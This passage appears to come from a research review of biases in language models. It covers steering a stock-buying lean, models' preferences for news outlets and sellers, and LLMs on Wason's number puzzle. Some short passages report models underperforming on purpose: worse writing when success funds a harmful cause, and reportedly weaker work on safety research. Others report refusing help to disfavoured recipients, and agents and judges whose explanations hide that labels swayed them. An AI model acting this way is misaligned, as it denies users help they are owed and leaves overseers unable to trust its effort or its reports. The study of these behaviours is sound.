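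Park and colleagues also checked whether adjusting the neuron damaged other abilities. They ran seven benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, reading and finance, at three settings of the adjustment. The largest drop was 1.60 percentage points, on classifying the tone of financial news, and no drop remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the 105 comparisons, 14 could not have shown any harm, because the neutral setting for Gemma and Mistral leaves the neuron unadjusted.

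At a setting that made it lean toward selling, Qwen3-8B gained 4.04 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This was larger than any drop in score. The gain was 2.57 points at the neutral setting and 1.59 at one that favoured buying. These gains are welcome, but they suggest that the coordinate affects something broader than opinions about shares, perhaps a general readiness to accept positive claims.

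Two steering methods that change many more activations than the dial controlled the lean about as well. In these models, contrastive activation addition changes between 3,840 and 5,120 activations per token, and representation engineering changes between 20,480 and 40,960. Both could bring the lean to zero in all five models. Contrastive activation addition caused four significant benchmark losses out of 105, and representation engineering caused two. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, both could reach any score from −1 to 1, while the dial reached only −0.818 to +0.615. The dial's main advantage is that it is simple and intervenes at a single point, as the difference in side effects is small.

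### Whether the model still follows the evidence

Park and colleagues also checked whether the calibrated models still followed the evidence. Before and after calibration, they varied the mix of four pieces of evidence from all bearish (reasons to sell) to all bullish (reasons to buy) and fitted the curve π(x) = tanh(k(x − δ)). A good remedy should bring the neutral point, δ, to zero without lowering the slope, k.

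| Model | δ before | δ after | k before | k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.346 | +0.019 | 1.806 | 1.978 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.317 | +0.036 | 2.083 | 1.994 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | −0.043 | +0.001 | 1.557 | 1.588 |

All three models became nearly neutral, and their slopes changed by 10% or less. Let x be the number of bullish items minus the number of bearish items, divided by four, so that it runs from −1 to 1. With one bullish item and three bearish ones, x = −0.5. Before calibration, Qwen3-8B's score at that point is tanh(1.806 × (−0.5 + 0.346)) = −0.27, so the model buys in (1 − 0.27)/2, or about 36%, of trials. After calibration, the score is tanh(1.978 × (−0.5 − 0.019)) = −0.77, and the model buys in about 11% of trials.

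| Bullish / bearish items | Qwen3-8B buys, before | Qwen3-8B buys, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 / 3 | 36% | 11% |
| 2 / 2 | 78% | 48% |
| 3 / 1 | 96% | 87% |
| 4 / 0 | 99% | 98% |

The calibrated model distinguishes better between mildly good and mildly bad evidence. Moving from one bullish item to three raises its buying rate by 76 percentage points, compared with 59 before calibration. Most of this improvement comes from the shift in δ, because the original model already bought so often that good news could not raise the rate much.

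This is the best evidence in the comparison that a remedy passed both tests, but it applies only to the single-neuron adjustment. Park and colleagues did not fit the curve for the three prompts. Llama-4-Scout's score of +0.003 with hidden names looks excellent, but without a curve we can't tell whether the model weighs evidence well or answers almost at random.

### Which fault the dial corrected

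Every prompt contained four items, so an initial lean, like Model A's, and unequal weighing, like Model B's, could produce the same curve. The calculation below uses Park and colleagues' fitted numbers but is not one of their results.

Qwen3-8B's original curve fits a model that starts with odds of 3.5 to 1 for buying and treats both sides fairly, with each item multiplying or dividing the odds by about 2.5. It fits equally well a model that starts at even odds but multiplies them by 3.4 for each reason to buy and divides them by only 1.8 for each reason to sell. The two descriptions agree whenever there are four items and disagree when there are more or fewer. Suppose that the dial divides the odds by 3.5 in every case:

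| Reasons for / against | Initial lean: before | Initial lean: after | Unequal weighing: before | Unequal weighing: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78% | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| 1 / 1 | 78% | 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 / 2 | 78% | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 / 4 | 78% | 50% | 92% | 78% |

If Qwen3-8B had an initial lean toward buying, the single-neuron adjustment has removed it, but if the model weighs evidence unequally, the adjustment has corrected for this only in prompts with two items on each side. The slopes in the earlier table can't distinguish these cases, because k would stay the same under either a constant shift in the odds or a change that made each reason to buy count for less and each reason to sell count for more by the same amount.

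Other experiments suggest that steering does act like a constant shift. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a certain personality, such as a narcissist, would answer questions. At the same time they steered the model toward or away from that personality. A simple formula predicted how often it would give the matching answer:

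log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In this formula m is the strength of the steering, b is the model's initial lean and N is the number of examples. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the data. The steering term doesn't depend on the number of examples, so steering has the same effect on the log odds as a change in the initial lean. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula no longer held when the steering was very strong.

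Li and colleagues found limits to what a steering vector can do in their coin-toss experiments. A vector applied throughout adds an offset that new tosses do not remove. A vector added only once, at the end of the existing record, changed the probability that two 8-billion-parameter models gave to heads on the next toss, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect. They also tried to give a short record the weight of a long one by adding a vector for the difference between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the steered record still had the weight of only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a real long record.

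Together, the two experiments suggest that steering is better suited to correcting an initial lean than to changing how a model weighs evidence, although coin tosses are very different from share tips and the dial uses a different kind of direction. Varying the number of balanced items would show whether Qwen3-8B had an initial lean or a fault in how it weighed evidence.

### Preferences the dial leaves in place

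The dial changes a model's overall tendency to buy but, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, does not target preferences for particular companies or sectors. Correcting the overall tendency can even make those preferences more visible. In the original stock experiment, DeepSeek-V3 bought technology shares in 96% of balanced trials and shares in one of its least favoured sectors in about 83%. If a dial lowered the model's log odds of buying by the same amount for both groups, until the two averaged zero, the model would buy technology shares in about 69% of trials and the others in about 31%. The preference for technology would be no stronger than before, but it would be easier to see because the model would no longer buy both groups in most trials.

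Park and colleagues' simulated trading showed something similar. Each week, Qwen3-8B scored 427 stocks after receiving headlines about the market and each stock's sector. Without the adjustment, many stocks had the highest possible score. As the researchers increased the adjustment toward selling, the scores spread out and the model ranked the stocks more clearly. But the model was given no news about individual companies, so the headlines were the same for any two companies in the same sector. Apart from random variation in the answers, any difference between their scores had to come from what the model already associated with their names.

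At the strongest settings, portfolios of the 100 top-ranked stocks earned a better return for their risk than 95% of random portfolios. The test covered only 28 weeks and ignored trading costs, and Park and colleagues do not present the approach as a profitable strategy. A model that is neutral on average can still rank companies by preference, which matters more than the returns for anyone trying to remove built-in preferences.

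Steering can also target a single asset. Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, found a pattern of activity in Gemma 3 27B that responds selectively to text about Bitcoin. The effects of steering it were modest: amplifying the pattern raised Bitcoin's share of the model's suggested portfolios by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing it lowered the share by 4.6. Wu also found that at one layer, steering in more than 80% of random directions changed Bitcoin's rank among eight assets, so steering experiments need random directions for comparison to show that an effect is specific to the chosen pattern.

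### Other models and other tasks

Activation steering works better in some cases than in others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that later studies dampened the early optimism, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which the same vector helped on some inputs and had the opposite effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors built from contrasting examples are less reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in different directions, or when the activations for the two kinds of example overlap.

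Reasoning models may be harder to steer. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar steered Llama-3.1-8B on questions that tempt people into common errors of judgement, such as ignoring base rates. The model gave the tempting wrong answer between 31% and 69% of the time, depending on the strength of the steering. In a sibling model trained to reason step by step, the rate moved by no more than 5 points and followed no clear pattern. However, all three of Park and colleagues' steering methods could bring DeepSeek-R1-14B to neutral. Some reasoning models can therefore be steered, but a method that works on an ordinary model may not work on them.

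A setting that works for one task may also fail on another. Park and colleagues built a research agent from Qwen3-8B and gave it the latest earnings calls of 417 companies. For each company, the agent wrote four search queries, saw short previews of ten passages, opened four of them, then made a decision and wrote a memo. On this task it leaned so strongly toward buying that the researchers had to recalibrate the single-neuron adjustment from −11.44 to −34.42.

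The recalibrated single-neuron adjustment changed the evidence the agent gathered and emphasized, as well as its final decision. Searches for bad news became 88% more common. The share of negative statements in the passages the agent opened rose by 41%, and the emphasis on them in its memos rose by 74%. An initial lean can therefore affect which evidence a model collects, as in the biased search that Nickerson described in people. Checking only how a model weighs the evidence it already has would miss this part of the problem.

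The evidence in the main experiment was balanced by design, so buying half the time was a sensible target. Real earnings calls are not balanced this way, so the right amount of bad news is harder to determine. If most of the companies had reported good results, an agent that recommended selling half of them would have been too pessimistic. The earnings-call experiment shows that the single-neuron adjustment can influence an agent's research, but not that it made the result fairer.

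Park and colleagues also tested whether the single-neuron adjustment and an instruction keep their effect in long prompts. They set both to make Qwen3-8B equally bearish with a short prompt, then lengthened the prompt from about 550 tokens to about 16,000 by inserting earnings calls from unrelated companies. The summary of the company being judged stayed at the end, just before the request. The instruction's effect faded as the prompt grew, while the adjustment's held steady. This makes sense because the adjustment adds a constant at every token, so it does not depend on text from earlier in the prompt. Repeating the instruction next to the final request might have narrowed the gap. The test also used a deliberate lean toward selling, so it does not show that a neutral setting would stay neutral in a prompt of the same length.

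### Choosing a target

All of this assumes that someone has decided how far the model should lean toward buying or selling. Park and colleagues treat zero as one possible setting, and they also calibrated the adjustment to +0.3 and −0.3. Shares have tended to rise over long periods, so a pension fund holding them for decades could reasonably want a model to buy when news about a company is evenly balanced. A fund that bets on falling prices would want it to sell. For such clients, the problem with Qwen3-8B is that nobody chose its lean, which differs from Mistral's for reasons unrelated to their needs.

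Most firms can't use the single-neuron adjustment on the strongest commercial models, because it requires access to a model's activations, which the companies selling those models don't provide. CFA Institute instead advises investment firms to compare models from different providers, vary the wording and order of the information, mask company names where appropriate, and have a person review important decisions. Firms that run their own models would need to recalibrate the adjustment whenever the model or the task changes.

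## Preferences for particular news outlets, journals and sellers

When a language model searches the web for someone, it chooses which articles, papers or products that person sees, and the publisher's or seller's name can affect that choice. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, call this a *latent source preference*. They tested twelve models, all small by the standards of late 2026, from six providers and found strong preferences in several of them. Telling the models to ignore the source did little to reduce these preferences. But a preference for a good newspaper, unlike a general lean toward buying shares, may be something the user wants.

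### Asking about sources and watching models choose

Khan and colleagues measured preferences in two ways. In the direct test, a model was given only the names of two sources and ranked them. It ranked news outlets by journalistic standards, journals by the quality of their papers, and shopping sites by quality and reliability. In the indirect test, the model was given two news stories with the same content in different words, each under a different outlet's name, and chose the one it would rather publish. The researchers did the same with paraphrased abstracts under different journals' names and with identical products on different shopping sites. They balanced the order of the options so that a model that always picked the first one would not appear to favour any source.

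For each source s they calculated a preference percentage:

P(s) = comparisons that s won / all comparisons that included s

The spread of these percentages (their standard deviation) shows how strong a model's preferences are. It is zero if every source wins half of its comparisons. The highest possible value is just under 30 points, for a model that puts all the sources in a strict order and always picks the higher one. These are the spreads for five pairs of models, with the larger model of each pair first:

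| Model | News, direct | News, indirect | Shops, direct | Shops, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 26.8 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
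| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. The larger model had stronger preferences in all five pairs in the indirect shop test, but in only three in the indirect news test, and the gap between the two Phi models is small. Post-training also matters. A DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B had a spread of only 4.1 in the indirect news test, compared with 19.0 for Meta's own version.

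A spread of zero does not prove that a model is fair. Two of the smallest models chose each shop in exactly half of its comparisons, as a model would if it always picked the product in the same position.

Models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources in a similar order, possibly because their training texts overlap. This limits the value of CFA Institute's advice to compare models from different providers, because if the models share a preference, their agreement will look like confirmation.

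The direct test produced much larger spreads than the indirect one, which Khan and colleagues read as a sign of stronger preferences. The difference could also come from the design. As in Park and colleagues' stock test, each model gave only its most probable answer, so a slight preference could decide every comparison between two names shown alone. In the indirect test, the wording of the stories can also affect the choice. The two tests can still disagree sharply. Ministral-8B ranked shopping sites in a nearly strict order when asked about them, but the site's name made almost no difference when the model chose between products. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely with the model and the type of source, and Khan and colleagues recommend testing a model under conditions close to its actual use.

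Economists call what people say they want a *stated preference* and what their choices imply a *revealed preference*. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to three commercial models. They asked each model about a general principle, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then gave it a concrete case, such as choosing "she" or "he" for a nurse. Small changes to the case often changed the choice. Some of the cases match their principles only loosely. For example, one general question asks whether people value looks over money in a partner, but its case asks the model to pick a partner for itself. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also object to relying on forced choices between two options, because these mix genuine preferences with other influences.

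### Hiding and swapping the names of news outlets

The stories in the indirect test were synthetic and nearly interchangeable. To see whether source preferences matter when articles differ more, Khan and colleagues used articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model saw one article of each kind and chose the one that best met journalistic standards. The researchers ran the task with the outlets' names shown, hidden, and swapped between articles. In a left-right swap, for example, the left-leaning article carried the right-leaning outlet's name and vice versa.

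Hiding the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially. With the names visible, most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, although several smaller models chose about evenly. When the names were swapped, right-leaning articles still did well under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, which shows that much of the preference was for the outlet rather than the article. Khan and colleagues describe source preferences as adding to a skew against right-leaning stories, which implies that some of the skew came from the articles themselves. Their discussion gives no average size for these shifts, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

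The researchers tried an instruction that told the model, "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources", and asked it to focus on whether the article gave a well-rounded view and supported its claims with evidence. The instruction did little to reduce the preference, and at times the models favoured left-leaning and centrist articles even more.

Khan and colleagues conclude that attempts to make models disregard their source preferences largely failed. Similar instructions have also worked poorly in hiring and stock decisions, but this conclusion rests on one wording in one task. The instruction also put new weight on a well-rounded view, which could favour some articles regardless of source. Running the same instruction with the source names hidden would show how much of the change came from the new criteria.

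Their other study with real data used 59,375 product listings from Amazon, each offered by several sellers. The researchers did not hide or swap seller names, because few of the sellers are well known. They tested which features of an offer affected the models' choices and whether instructions could change that. When told to choose based on price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to choose based on delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

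Telling a model what to look for therefore had a clearer effect than telling it what to ignore. The comparison is uneven because the Amazon sellers had little reputation to influence the model's choice. Even when told to choose by price, GPT-4.1-Nano failed to pick the cheapest seller in 30% of cases.

An instruction can work much better if it stops the model from reading the name at all. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a file of questions with four answers each. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four different models. An agent that ignored these labels would pick each one 25% of the time. Both agents favoured answers attributed to a more capable model. Asking them to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude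 Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the question and answer columns removed it in both.

That stricter instruction is a form of anonymisation that the agent carries out itself. It depends on the name being in a separate column. A news article often mentions its own publisher in the text, so a similar instruction would need a step that removes those mentions.

A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether a name influenced its decision. In the grading test, neither agent's messages to the user mentioned using the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models acting as judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's, but rarely mentioned the label in their explanations. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that file names also biased the scores that model judges gave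 to identical texts, and suggests scrambling such details before the analysis.

### When a source's reputation is evidence

An obvious objection to all of this is that a source's reputation is evidence. A reader who can't check a story has good reason to trust a newspaper that is usually right over one that often makes mistakes. Suppose that one newspaper is right about yes-or-no questions 95% of the time and another 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they disagree. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the first newspaper is right are:

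(0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (0.80 / 0.20) = 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75

This is a probability of about 83%. A model that could not see the names could only guess, and would be right half the time. Khan and colleagues recognise this, and take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

The objection is strongest for shopping. When two sites offer the same product at the same price, the offers differ only in the site, and buyers reasonably care about delivery and customer support. The objection also applies to the paired news stories. If two stories are equally good, a sensible editor might always choose the one from the more reputable outlet, so the indirect test can't distinguish a slight reliance on reputation from a heavy one. AllSides is a better test because the articles differ, but Khan and colleagues had no independent measure of the articles' quality. Their results therefore show that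 outlet names affected the models' choices, but not that the names had too much influence. Adding known errors to some of the articles would show whether a trusted name leads a model to overlook them.

Some of the preferences look sensible. Papers on health under the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) won 96% of their comparisons, while papers on computer vision under the same name won only 19%. The name of the electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A fixed preference for famous names would not produce such differences. There were exceptions. For example, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist workshop on machine translation for papers on computational linguistics.

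Khan and colleagues tested the objection more directly by replacing names with credentials. They showed a model an outlet's number of social media followers, founding year or age in years. For journals, they showed it the h5-index, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers. They counted a preference as rational if it favoured more followers, a longer history or a higher h5-index.

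The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index but treated the other credentials inconsistently. Some models preferred outlets with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour fewer followers in the direct test but more in the indirect one. Models also often responded differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, although both give the same information.

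The inconsistency over age is the clearest fault, because no view about old newspapers could justify it. Disagreement about followers is easier to defend, since a popular outlet may have low standards. But a model that reverses its preference between the two tests is not applying a consistent standard to follower counts. So the objection holds for only some preferences, and a model's preference for a source does not reliably match that source's credentials.

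That trust can also depend on how the name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the organisation's handle on X, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by inventing a name or address that resembles a trusted one.

Hiding the source would prevent that kind of impersonation and remove the inconsistent preferences, but it would also remove the useful ones. A model that can't see where a medical paper appeared loses a clue to whether experts have reviewed it, much as hiding company names made GPT-4o-mini's credit forecasts less accurate. Hiding the source does the most harm when the text makes claims that the reader can't check, and less when the model is judging clarity or balance, which are visible in the text. A compromise would be to replace the name with a credential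 the user considers relevant. The results for the h5-index suggest that models can use such a number consistently, at least when they compare journals.

### Whether preferences carry over to other behaviour

A model's preferences could affect the quality of its work as well as its recommendations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, using five unnamed frontier models and 72 possible recipients of donations. They had each model choose between every pair of recipients and used the choices to rank the recipients. They then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations and checked whether the rankings predicted the results.

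The rankings predicted donation advice almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is somewhat expected, because asking which recipient a model prefers is very close to asking which one a user should donate to. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. A more informative result is that all five models refused to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they ranked lower, so a user could receive less help without knowing why.

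Preferences had little effect on the quality of work. Slama and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the first two, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that involved using tools or solving security puzzles, but they note that these tests were too small to detect a slight one.

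Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for an effect on writing, where a model has more room to vary its effort. They tested seven models on essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They first ranked each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings were stable enough to predict an average of 94% of the choices held back for testing.

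They then told each model that it was in a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each comparison used the same writing task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome. These were the results, leaving out ties:

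| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for strong effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no measurable difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect must be small. The models did write better when urged to make an effort, and the judges could detect the improvement.

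The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. This complicates the title's claim that preferences fail to become incentives. In three of the four sets of outcomes, both options saved lives, so even the less preferred outcome was a good one. Models' preferences among good outcomes may affect their effort little, while a strong aversion affects it noticeably. Zhou and Ackerman did not rank the harmful causes for each model, so their experiment can't show whether this is so.

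Simple preference tests can also fail to predict choices in more complicated settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that standard tests did not consistently predict how models played three games that set personal gain against the common good. Choices in one game helped predict choices in the others, which supports Khan and colleagues' advice to measure preferences in conditions similar to those in which the model will be used.

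Other evidence suggests that preferences can have wider effects. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

Betley and colleagues also found that preferences affected choices that should have been random. They had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a separate conversation to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Giving it a precise clock as a source of randomness lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often saw the time before deciding how to interpret it. A simulated coin toss lowered it to 0.14. With two options, heads and tails have an obvious meaning, so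 a model has less room to choose a rule that suits its preference.

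## Rule discovery: prompting and training models to look for counterexamples

In the stock and news experiments, researchers mostly chose the evidence models saw. A model that does its own research also has to decide what to look for, and Park and colleagues' earnings-call test showed that a lean toward buying can affect what it looks for. Psychologists have long studied biased search with a number puzzle, and Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of it in *Failing to Falsify*. All the models favoured tests that fitted their current guess. Asking them to look for counterexamples helped those that reasoned before answering, and training could teach a model some of this habit.

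### Wason's number puzzle

The puzzle comes from Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They tried to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted.

Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers must go up by two:

| Numbers tested | Fits the guess? | Experimenter's answer |
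|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 4, 7 | No | Yes |

The hidden rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Numbers that go up by two are always increasing, so the first three tests could only get a "yes", and more tests like them would not have exposed the mistake. Both rules predict a "yes" to 6, 8, 10 with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, under Bayes' rule, the answer favors neither rule. Only 2, 4, 7 shows that the guess is wrong. Tests like the first three can still eliminate other ideas, as 1, 3, 5 eliminates "three even numbers".

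Wason reported that six of the 29 participants found the rule without first announcing a wrong one, and that 21 found it eventually. He calculated the ratio of *incompatible* tests, which contradict the participant's current guess, to *compatible* tests, which fit it. This ratio, I:C, averaged 1.79 among those who were right the first time and 0.24 among the others.

### The puzzle for language models

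Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models in a total of eleven settings, because they ran three Qwen3 models both with and without a thinking mode that makes them reason before answering. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o answered directly, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama-70B reasoned first.

Each starting set of numbers fitted four rules. For instance, the set 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "all positive", "at least one prime" and "never increasing". Each rule was the hidden rule in a separate episode. With four groups of rules and five starting sets per group, this made 80 test episodes. Each episode had 45 turns, and in each turn the model stated its guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule.

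An episode counted as a success if any of the model's guesses matched the hidden rule. The model was never told whether a guess was right, and it could drop a correct guess without losing credit. Success therefore means only that the model guessed the right rule at some point, even if it didn't settle on that rule.

The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with two prompts based on experiments with people. The *Think-in-Opposites* prompt instructs the model to pick one feature of an example and test numbers with the opposite feature. Suppose the starting numbers are 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is "all even". A model that guesses "the second and third numbers are equal" might normally test 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, and get "yes" for both. With Think-in-Opposites, it would make those two numbers different, as in 2, 4, 6. The answer would still be "yes", which would show that they don't need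 to be equal.

*Dual-Goal* asks the model to find two rules, one for numbers that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other numbers, called MED. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". It carries the same information, but a number that would have received a "no" is now an example of something the model is trying to describe.

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes an earlier experiment in which the labels DAX and MED greatly improved people's success at Wason's puzzle, although participants ran even fewer tests that contradicted their guess than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two separate ideas and looked for examples of each.

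### Which models improved

The table shows the average results for each group of models. It separates episodes in which the model's first guess was right from those in which it found the rule after testing.

| Group and prompt | Right at first guess | Right after testing | Total success | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, ordinary | 10.6% | 31.7% | 42.3% | 0.30 |
| Thinking, Think-in-Opposites | 8.5% | 46.1% | 54.6% | 0.46 |
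| Thinking, Dual-Goal | 10.4% | 46.7% | 57.1% | 0.65 |
| No thinking, ordinary | 11.5% | 7.3% | 18.8% | 0.44 |
| No thinking, Think-in-Opposites | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.0% | 0.50 |
| No thinking, Dual-Goal | 8.3% | 4.5% | 12.8% | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report in their summary that the prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the results for only the six thinking settings, when the two prompts are averaged. Across all eleven settings, success rose from 32% to 39%.

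Both prompts produced statistically significant gains in the thinking models. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to about 60% with either prompt, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's rose from 73% to 78%. Without thinking mode, Think-in-Opposites raised average success by about 6 percentage points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by the same amount.

Qwen3-32B without thinking mode fell from 33% to 10% with Dual-Goal, and in all of its successful episodes the first guess was already right, so it never found the rule through testing. The same was true of GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt. Models without thinking mode had to reply with only the guess or the numbers, which left no room to work out what earlier answers implied, so counterexamples were of little use to them. Dual-Goal asked for two rules under the same restriction, which may explain the drop.

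Thinking mode raised the success rates of the three Qwen3 models from 6% to 21%, 23% to 34% and 33% to 41%, but it did not make them look for more counterexamples. I:C fell in all three, and with thinking mode on, only about one in eight of Qwen3-32B's tests contradicted its guess. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the models better at finding a rule that fitted all the answers so far.

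Models tended to succeed more often in settings with a higher I:C, but this doesn't prove that the extra counterexamples caused the improvement. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to run tests that contradict its idea, so a higher I:C partly shows that the model followed the instruction. QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% with this prompt, although its I:C hardly changed. Longer reasoning may explain some of the gains, since Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn with Dual-Goal, but not all of them. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 34% to 58% with Dual-Goal while it wrote almost the same amount.

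In a further experiment, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, told them that each was equally likely and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled I:C in the two larger models, but the success rate stayed at 79% in one and rose from 77% to 79% in the other. The smallest model improved from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the easier task. Counterexamples may also help mainly by giving a model new ideas about the rule, which it doesn't need when the possible rules are already listed.

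### When the hidden rule is narrow

Klayman and Ha object to treating every test that fits a guess as a sign of confirmation bias, because such a test can prove the guess wrong if the guess is too broad. Suppose the starting numbers are −1, −21, −81, the hidden rule is "all end in 1" and the model guesses "all odd". The numbers 3, 5, 7 fit the guess, and the answer "no" shows that it is wrong. Any test with an even number, such as 2, 4, 6, goes against the guess, but the answer is "no" under either rule, so the test can't tell them apart.

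Wason's puzzle is the reverse case, because "goes up by two" is much narrower than "increasing". A person who doesn't know the rule usually can't tell which case applies. Klayman and Ha therefore ask which kind of test is more likely to expose a wrong guess. They define two error rates:

z⁺ = the chance that numbers fitting the guess do not fit the rule

z⁻ = the chance that numbers not fitting the guess do fit the rule

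A compatible test exposes a wrong guess with probability z⁺, and an incompatible test with probability z⁻. If the guess and the rule each cover the same share p of all possible sets of numbers, then:

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

This holds because, when a guess and a rule cover the same number of sets, as many sets fit only the guess as fit only the rule. When p is below one half, fewer sets fit the guess than don't, so errors make up a larger share of the sets that fit. About one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order. If a wrong guess covered the same share, testing a set that fits the guess would be five times as likely to expose the error as testing one that doesn't.

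Klayman and Ha argue that most real questions are like this because they concern something uncommon, such as who will develop a rare disease. A researcher testing a theory about that disease will usually find mistakes faster by examining people predicted to develop it, because most people predicted to stay healthy will do so whether or not the theory is right.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Many are, such as "at least one odd number", which covers about seven-eighths of all possible sets. But three of the 16 test rules ("all prime", "all cubes" and "all end in 1") each cover less than 1%.

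The results for different kinds of rule give a rough idea of whether this matters. These are average success rates for the six thinking settings:

| Kind of rule | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the numbers | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd or even | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive or negative | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Other number properties | 65% | 71% | 57% |

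The last row contains all three narrow rules and two broader ones. Dual-Goal raised I:C for these rules in all six settings, but average success fell from 65% to 57%. Think-in-Opposites also raised the average I:C, but success rose slightly. These results support Klayman and Ha only weakly, because the row mixes broad and narrow rules. The breakdown also implies totals about four points lower than the main results, so small differences in it mean little.

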